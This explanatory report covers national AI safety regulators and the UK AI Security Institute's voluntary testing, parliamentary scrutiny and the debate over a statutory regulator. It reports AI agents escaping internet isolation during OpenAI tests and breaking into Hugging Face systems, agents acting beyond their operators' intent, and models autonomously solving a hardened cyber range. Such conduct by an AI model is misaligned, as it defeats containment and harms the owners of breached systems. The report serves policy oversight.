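# National AI safety regulators: their mandates, powers and public accountability

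## What a regulator can be empowered to do, and to whom it answers

A regulator is a public body that can impose legally binding requirements on others and enforce them. Regulators oversee things such as medicines, aircraft, banks and water companies. The United Kingdom alone has around 90, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). Few countries have a regulator that deals mainly with the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several governments have instead set up bodies that test AI models and give advice, and others have left AI to an existing ministry.

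A body's mandate is the set of purposes and subjects that a law or a minister assigns to it. A body with a broad mandate may still have no power to act against a company that refuses to cooperate. Accountability is the body's duty to explain and justify its acts to someone who can impose consequences.

### Regulators, institutes and ministries

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies AI models and gives advice, usually without the power to compel anyone. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

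A ministry is a government department headed by a politician. It writes policy and drafts laws, and it can sometimes act directly against a company using powers the legislature granted for another purpose. It lacks independence, meaning protection of its decisions, budget and leadership from ministers and from the firms it oversees.

Whether a company breaks the law by refusing a body's request is a better test of these differences than the body's name. The EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as the national institutes, but it also has the task of enforcing binding law, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The UK and US institutes cannot force a developer to do anything. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Toward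 a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats both changes as signs of a retreat from the word "safety".

### Some terms from AI

The UK government has described AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. People still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A mandate to "promote AI safety" therefore does little on its own to define what a regulator should do.

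Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can withdraw a model later. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and after that it cannot recall the copies, even if a regulator orders it to. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, whether or not it later releases the model.

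A safety framework is a developer's written account of which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. CSIS compared nine schemes for governing frontier AI: six US state bills, a chapter of the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments and one company's proposal. All nine expect developers to have a safety framework, publish it, often with redactions, and assess and mitigate risks. A regulator working under such rules spends much of its time making sure that companies follow their own frameworks.

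In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks on their own) got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

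Legislators in several countries now cite the incident. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered it.

### Powers, in rough order of force

- Information power is legal power to demand documents, data or answers from a developer. Japan has a mild version: Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe a statute under which the government may ask for information and publicise non-compliance, but may not fine a company.
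- Access power is legal power to obtain the model itself for testing. The US government has agreements to test models from five developers before release, CSIS reports, but the arrangement is voluntary, so it has the access without the power.
- Rule-making power allows a body or a minister to write binding detail under a general law. British ministers gained one in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found that they had not used it by October.
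- Approval power is legal power to forbid release until the body has agreed to it. Medicines regulators hold it over new drugs, and OpenAI itself argued in 2023 for licensing the most powerful models.
- A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix a named fault or reduce a named risk, as when an aviation regulator tells airlines to replace a defective part.
- A stop order is a binding instruction to pause, restrict or withdraw a model, or to halt its training. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic.
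- A penalty is a fine or other punishment for breaking a rule or defying an order. The EU AI Office can fine developers of general-purpose models, according to the website veda.ng.

The order of the list is only rough. Every other power on it depends on penalties, since a company can ignore a demand for documents if it faces no penalty for doing so. Approval powers and stop orders can both keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A model that needs approval must wait for a slow or understaffed regulator, whereas a model subject only to a stop order can be released until the regulator acts. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the second arrangement, under which the public carries more of the risk.

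Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities about specified failures or near misses. These reports give a regulator the facts it would act on when using the stronger powers. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, while California's S.B. 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

### What the powers need in order to work

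A regulator needs skilled staff to use its powers. A demand for documents achieves little if nobody in the office can tell which test results are missing. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee heard that Britain had 20 inspectors for about 40,000 employment agencies. It also heard from the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority that some other regulators could pay 30 to 50 per cent more than his. Private firms pay even more for digital skills, and an AI regulator has to compete for staff with the companies it oversees. Seconding people from industry fills some posts but creates conflicts of interest that the regulator then has to manage.

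Besides staff, each power has its own requirements. The power of access requires secure computers and enough time before release for the results to matter. Rule-making needs a clear grant of authority in the parent law, or a court may strike the rules down. Approval needs a timetable that the regulator can keep. A pharmaceutical company told the Lords committee that a shortage of resources at the medicines regulator had caused "considerable delays in clinical trial applications". A corrective order works only if the fault has a known remedy. In AI this is often uncertain, because testers can show that a model does something dangerous without anyone knowing how to train the behaviour out. A stop order works only while somebody can still switch the model off. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep a full-shutdown capability, but CSIS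 found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

The law must also define whom it covers. US bills usually set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, its cost or the developer's revenue. South Korea's statute classes a model as "high-performance" partly on the basis of 10^26 training operations. Such thresholds are easy to write into law, but outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model meets them because the developer holds the figures. They also exclude smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The EU sets lower thresholds and lets officials designate smaller models as well. This covers more models but leaves developers less sure in advance whether the rules will apply.

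Definitions of harm matter as much. Current US bills set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and all of them name cyberattacks. But it is debatable whether a model that can break into company networks meets that threshold until someone has used it to do so.

Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate. A government can enforce its law against them through whatever they have in the country, such as an office, paying customers or money in a bank. South Korea requires certain foreign providers to appoint a domestic representative, whom the authorities can serve with legal papers. If a company has no presence in the country, the government can still try to block its service or punish local firms that use it, but neither step does much about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

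### A yardstick for oversight bodies

Prabhakar and colleagues have turned requirements like these into a scoring scheme for national AI policy, with 25 criteria and a scale from 1 to 5. Seven of the more detailed tests directly concern regulators.

| Test | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated oversight body | Nobody has responsibility | A dedicated body whose primary mandate covers all major policy areas |
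| Independence and authority | No stated independence or distinct legal authority | Independence in statute, with broad powers to investigate, make rules and enforce |
| Resources and expertise | No mention of either | Substantial ring-fenced, long-term funding and plans to recruit and train specialists |
| Coordination between agencies | No mention | Permanent machinery with leadership, resources and protocols for joint action |
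| Compliance monitoring | No mechanism | Regular audits and reporting |
| Enforcement | No penalties | A range of penalties, with provision for serious violations |
| Legal status | A strategy or white paper | Broad primary legislation with strong penalties |

On the last test alone, the paper gives the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 and Singapore's detailed but non-binding guidance a 2. It does not score whole countries, and its scores are based on policies as written, so a policy can score well even if its regulator never opens a case.

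Two features limit its use here. The test for independence measures both independence and authority, so a ministry with sweeping powers and no independence fits none of the five descriptions well. That test also makes up less than one per cent of a country's total under the default weights, so the separate marks are far more informative than the total. Prabhakar and colleagues advise reading the category and criterion results first.

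A larger gap is that none of the seven tests measures whether the oversight body answers to a legislature. The accountability criterion covers who is liable when an AI system does harm and how victims obtain redress. A body could therefore score 5 on all seven tests and never have to explain a decision to an elected politician.

### The means of accountability

Statutory objectives come first, since nobody can judge a regulator without knowing what the legislature wanted from it. They work best when they are few and ranked. The Competition and Markets Authority has a single duty, to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and its chair told the Lords committee that this gave it consistency of purpose. England's higher-education regulator, by contrast, had several general duties in no order of priority, which left it largely free to choose what to focus on. A long unranked list also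 lets a regulator defend almost any decision. AI regulators face this problem too. The Centre for Future Generations observes that the EU AI Office and its Singaporean counterpart must weigh safety against promoting innovation and adoption.

Ministerial direction can settle such trade-offs, and in principle it gives the public an elected person to blame. The Lords committee found that British ministers too often sent regulators a list of the government's interests without making the hard choice between them. It wanted regulators' boards to have the power to ask for guidance. Ministerial direction on a single case is harder to justify, because a company that loses the argument with the regulator can then take it to the minister.

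Power over appointments is less visible. In Britain, parliamentary committees question some candidates before they take office but cannot block them. Ministers appointed a children's commissioner in 2009, a director of fair access to universities in 2012 and a chief inspector of schools in 2016 even though the relevant committee had refused to endorse each candidate. Two other appointments, in 2011 and 2013, did not go ahead after similarly unfavourable committee reports.

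Removal is a stronger means of control, and in the United States it has just become much stronger. For decades the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for a legally sufficient cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection violates the Constitution, overruling a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). In a companion case the court voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). If Congress now created an AI commission on the older model, the president could dismiss its members at will.

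Whoever controls a regulator's budget can discipline it without giving an order. Charles Randell, a former chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told the Lords committee that central government can in effect "starve the regulator" where it controls the money. The FCA is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. The chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which depends on government funds, said this did not affect its independence and that he would tell the committee if ministers ever attached conditions. A budget vote can shrink a regulator but can't correct a particular decision.

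Annual reports, hearings and audits all review what a regulator has already done. Regulators write their own annual reports, and the Lords committee complained of "reams of dense information" instead of a clear account of performance. A former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom said that its yearly hearing in Parliament affected how it thought about its business plan, but committees tend to call regulators in after something has gone wrong. Draft research by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that 36 of 116 statutory regulators gave no evidence to any committee between 2020 and 2023. The National Audit Office examines whether regulators deliver value for money, which is a narrower question than whether they made the right decisions. The Lords committee therefore proposed a new statutory body to help Parliament scrutinise regulators routinely.

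A court can cancel a regulator's decision, which no committee can do. It normally considers whether the regulator acted lawfully, and in some systems, where the statute allows a full appeal, it also considers whether the regulator was right. However, courts act only when someone sues, and the party with the money and motive to sue is usually the regulated company. A regulator is therefore much less likely to be taken to court for wrongly allowing a dangerous product than for wrongly blocking a safe one.

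Freedom-of-information laws let journalists and citizens request documents, but they commonly exempt trade secrets and national security. When a regulator publishes its reasons, anyone can read them without making a request, and courts and committees can test them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that disclosing a record of who decided what provides answerability, but that it becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, sanction or some other consequence.

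### Independence, accountability and secrecy

Legislatures keep regulators at a distance from ministers for reasons that apply well to AI. A former official told the Lords committee that the usual aims were to provide long-term stability and to guard against industry lobbying of ministers. Randell opposed more control by central government partly because, he said, governments are naturally "very accessible to large business interests". But the Transparency Taskforce, a campaign group, complains that people "can't vote out bad regulators" the way they can replace their representatives.

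The Lords committee proposed that elected politicians set the goals and decide the political trade-offs, regulators decide cases, and Parliament examine the results. This division is sensible, but it is harder to maintain in AI, where a single case can be a political trade-off. Whether a model can break into a company's network is a technical question, but delaying a large firm's flagship product for three months affects trade, investment and perhaps relations with another government. Ministers will therefore want a say in that decision, whatever the statute provides.

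Secrecy makes it harder to hold a regulator publicly accountable. Developers treat details of their models and tests as trade secrets, which is one reason that published safety frameworks have gaps. Security findings are even harder to disclose, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous may help attackers use it. A regulator that issues a stop order based on such findings cannot give complete reasons in public, and its head cannot answer every question in an open hearing. Public scrutiny is therefore least effective when the regulator issues a stop order, its strongest power. The powers to dismiss its head, direct its work and control its budget remain fully effective, but most of these belong to ministers, so secrecy tends to reduce the regulator's independence as well as its public accountability.

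Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which a supervisor reads the complete record of each important decision about a frontier system and the public sees a summary. Anything held back would carry a stated reason and a time limit, and the existence of every record would be public. Parliament has already used a related method. After the 2008 financial crisis, the House of Commons Treasury Committee placed specialist advisers inside the financial regulator to review its reports on failed banks, and the Lords committee suggested that others might do the same. Both schemes require the public to trust a few people who have seen the papers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a more radical lesson from the July incident. He told Axios (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026) that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret"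 and that every defender needs broad access to AI.

### The test scenario

This section uses one hypothetical dispute to compare bodies whose statutes have little in common. A foreign developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros announces that it will release a new frontier model in 30 days. On day 10, government testers find that the model can break into company networks. The developer disputes the finding and intends to release the model anyway.

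1. Who could demand the model, if the developer had not handed it over?
2. Who could delay the release?
3. What would defiance cost?
4. Who could appeal?
5. Who would be told?

The details of this case are chosen to test the law. The developer is foreign, so powers that stop at the border would not reach it. A fixed fine of €1 million would be trivial given its turnover, while a fine of one per cent of turnover would be €200 million. Few courts or committees finish anything in the 20 days that remain after the finding, so it matters a great deal whether an order stays in force while the developer appeals. The finding also describes a way to attack companies, so the firms most at risk have a strong claim to be told about it, although each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

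## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

The AI Security Institute is a unit of the British government that tests frontier AI models, often before release. It has more than 100 technical specialists and close ties to the Prime Minister. It has no legal power to demand models or documents, delay releases or punish anyone, so it can access unreleased models only if their developers agree.

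### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 to study the largest AI models. *New National Purpose*, a think-tank paper from the Tony Blair Institute, proposed strengthening the taskforce by having it report directly to the prime minister. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered that October, Sunak (2023) described understanding and addressing the risks of AI as a global responsibility. The institute opened the following month.

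No act of Parliament created the institute, so ministers define its mandate, and their accounts of it differ slightly. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described it in two written answers in 2026, both titled *Artificial Intelligence*. In March he told Parliament that the institute existed to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks, and that it also worked with security officials to make sure AI delivered growth (Narayan, 2026). In April he did not mention growth and said the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions and help make AI more secure and reliable (Narayan, 2026).

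The mandate changed most in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also told it to test models from any source, open or closed, and set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The mandate still covered the risk that AI systems might cause harm without human direction, though Kyle gave this only one paragraph near the end of the letter.

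*AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, which carry serious risks of their own. Kyle presented the change as a matter of focus. He changed the mandate in a conference speech and explained his reasons to Parliament afterwards. If the institute's objectives had been set in statute, he would have needed Parliament's consent first.

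### Who is in charge and who pays

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government abolished that department in 2026. Its current parent department is hard to identify. The institute's website still lists it under the old department. Narayan now holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office announces the institute's senior appointments and issues press releases with it, so it appears to be the parent department in practice.

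Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new group that reports directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute's staff can therefore reach the head of government more easily than most regulators can. But they are not independent of him, because no law protects their jobs, budget or findings.

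The institute's funding is also hard to trace. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says the autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement gives no separate figure for the institute, so readers can't tell from it how much more testing the government has paid for.

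### How a voluntary test works

1. **Agreement.** The developer and the institute agree on a test. Narayan (2025), in an earlier answer called *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute evaluates models both before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.
2. **Access.** The developer lets the institute's staff use the model. For some tests it also switches off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders cannot do this to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer controls how deep the test goes as well as whether it happens.
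3. **Testing.** The staff set the model tasks that would matter if a criminal or a hostile state had it, such as breaking into a network. They also try to get round its safeguards.
4. **Private findings.** The staff tell the developer what they found and suggest mitigations. The developer decides whether to adopt them.
5. **Publication.** The institute publishes some results. In spring 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

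Narayan said in April that findings had led to "tangible changes" in models before release, but he named no model and described no change. If he is right, the institute does most good at the fourth step, though the public knows less about that step than any other. He put the number of models tested at "over 30", the same figure he had given the previous October.

The rules for the fifth step are unclear. No statute requires the institute to publish a result or sets out who decides when the institute, a minister and a developer disagree. In November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

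### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models practise attacks. The institute at first adapted public hacking puzzles, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). These were too simple and unrealistic to measure advanced models, and they lacked the monitoring a real company would have. So the institute began building its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

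In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that designing, building and securing the range took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design.

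The institute ran three OpenAI models on it.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

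The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is the more serious limit, because a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the test shows a large jump in ability between OpenAI's models.

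The institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and finished three days later, before the model's release. OpenAI launched it within about a week, and the institute published its results on 1 December. By then, OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, a threshold the company itself defines. The institute said its results supported the rating.

After the test, the institute had no power to require anything of OpenAI. It could not delay the launch, make the company keep the safeguards on, demand a report if someone defeated them, or require the company to submit its next model. The NCSC responded publicly to the results by telling organisations, as possible victims, to reassess their own resilience.

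### What the institute and ministers told Parliament

On 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting requested in July. The institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Byrne wrote that this was not how he expected public institutions to work with Parliament.

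On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting rules applied to such incidents and how confident ministers were in developers' own safety tests. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No reply seems to have appeared.

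Three days after her letter, Narayan addressed part of the subject in a written statement to the House, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He told MPs that over the summer several AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents, and so had the institute, a public body set up to study these risks. He said less about whether voluntary commitments were adequate. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, he said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

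The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Narayan returned to the House with a longer statement on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Testing of the latest generation was now under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the statement dealt with other things:

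- Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and ministers would extend the work.
- Officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, might help to identify and report near misses.
- The government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders to verify developers' claims about their systems.

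He did not say why access had been in doubt, whether Anthropic had refused it, what the developers had received in return or what would happen if a developer refused next time. He offered the institute no new powers. The statement showed MPs that access continued but left out the terms, which they would need to judge whether it will last.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for his own policy, because the institute has the expertise but, unlike the inspectors, no law to enforce. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers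 that could not control a system's risks, "do not release the system." This was only a request, because he had no power to order them to stop.

De Zoete appeared before Byrne's committee the next day. The order of witnesses, listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), made this a better test than a routine hearing. Four researchers came first, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how it put the researchers' evidence to the executives and asked how they worked with the institute. De Zoete came last, alongside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. By convention, British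 civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so he was not free to criticise the voluntary arrangement as the head of an independent regulator could.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask the companies at a hearing whether they should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Five weeks after the hearing, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

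The institute's frankest public statement began as private advice to the Prime Minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on 29 November by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI. He read from it the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. According to the transcript by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors' central judgement was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

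In the letter, the directors also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reported their figures on hacking. The institute measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. The length of task that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

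This was useful evidence for Parliament, and the directors gave their uncertainty along with their conclusion. Some of that uncertainty did not reach the public. The Straits Times attributes to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript those are Burnham's words, spoken after he read out a passage in which the directors called the question highly uncertain. No passage in his reading or in these reports names a developer that had refused a test or asks for legal powers. The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and a prime minister who disliked its conclusions could have kept it private.

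### The argument over voluntary testing

The institute's supporters can point to what it has obtained by asking, such as the unreleased model with its safeguards off that OpenAI supplied for Zero Energy. A developer that feared a fine might give testers only what the law required and have lawyers check every answer. Early access also lets developers fix faults before release, when a fix protects every user. Interesting work on unreleased models probably helps the institute recruit scientists whom a conventional regulator would struggle to attract. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents.

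The government adds that most AI does not need its own regulator. Narayan argued in April that existing regulators should oversee the vast majority of systems at the point of use, for example in a hospital or a bank. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that the institute complements those regulators with a deeper understanding of models before release, and that it often talks to the communications regulator Ofcom. This division of labour is reasonable for faults that appear in a particular use, but it offers less protection against a model that can break into any company's network, because the harm may begin with a user whom no regulator supervises.

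The main objection is that the developer being tested can end the arrangement. Anthropic's reported refusal and the weeks of diplomacy Narayan described suggest that this is a practical problem. The US government's involvement makes it worse, because British access to American models now seems to depend partly on a government with its own testing centre, CAISI, and its own export controls. Even a developer that cooperates has no duty to act on the testers' findings.

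Voluntary testing also gives developers a reason to avoid it. All three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, and the institute said that it expected to test other developers' models in future. A company that submits its model to a severe test may therefore attract alarming headlines that a less open rival avoids. If many companies avoid testing for this reason, the institute will see least of the models that most need it. The institute also has a reason to soften its criticism, since it needs the same companies to come back. No published evidence shows that it has softened a finding, and the Zero Energy report was unflattering. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they could not easily tell if it had.

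People also move between government and the developers. In her September letter, Onwurah said that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. A statutory regulator would recruit from the same small pool of people, so legal powers alone would not remove the problem.

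Burnham has so far tried to strengthen the arrangement by agreement, asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing. One of the four principles he gave the Liaison Committee was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage their risks, perhaps from inside the companies. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Some MPs doubt that requests will be enough and have called for a separate statutory regulator.

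### The test scenario

In Britain, the government testers in the scenario would come from the institute, and they would have access to the model only because the developer had agreed to provide it. If the developer cut off that access on day 11, the day after the finding, the testers could not force the developer to restore it, even to repeat the disputed test.

The institute could not delay the release either. It could advise the developer to wait, and it could warn ministers. Burnham might then call the developer's chief executive, as he did with the head of Anthropic in November. If the developer refused to wait, it would lose some goodwill and perhaps some customers, but the institute could not fine it.

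Because the institute would have issued no order, the developer would have nothing to appeal against. It could dispute the finding with the testers and in the press, but no tribunal would protect it from a mistaken finding or make a correct one binding.

Ministers and the NCSC would probably hear of the finding first. Companies at risk, Parliament and the public would hear only if the institute or a minister chose to tell them. The Zero Energy results came out 18 days after testing ended. At that pace the public would learn of the finding on day 28, two days before the release, and a dispute with the developer could easily use up those two days.

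## The proposed UK regulator: Parliament's case and the government's refusal

No British law lets officials demand an unreleased AI model or stop its release. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for new legislation, and one also asked for a new regulator. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release, arguing that it could make Britain lose access to models built abroad.

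### Promises since 2024

The Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. No such bill had appeared by October 2026, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

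ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, points to two further commitments. Peter Kyle, the former science secretary, said Labour would work to make developers' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy published in January 2025, the government also promised to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body, but it has not yet done so. A statutory institute would not necessarily be a regulator, because Parliament could protect its budget and independence without giving it any power over developers.

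Burnham's abolition of the technology department made it harder to tell who was responsible for the missing bill. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Because a department has to draft the bill, the reorganisation may have prolonged the delay, but it cannot explain the original delay, since the promise was already two years old.

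Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried to legislate without the government. His AI (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law unless ministers find time for them in the Commons. On 4 June 2026 he secured a short debate on AI regulation in the Lords. One speaker said that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The same speaker added that ministers were legislating on cyber security across all sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety.

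Lord Harper (2026), a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. His approach resembles the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, and it has the same weakness with frontier models.

### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, deals directly with frontier AI. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents. The committee wants Britain to use more AI, and it cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people will not adopt technology they distrust and that recent incidents have damaged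 their trust. That is plausible, but the estimates do not show that regulation would help produce the gain.

The committee calls the institute's work invaluable but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. It then lists ten gaps in British policy. The right-hand column below gives the kind of law that would close each gap, inferred from the gap itself.

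| Gap | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Published thresholds at which officials must act |
| Access to models | An access power |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A duty to let outside experts check them |
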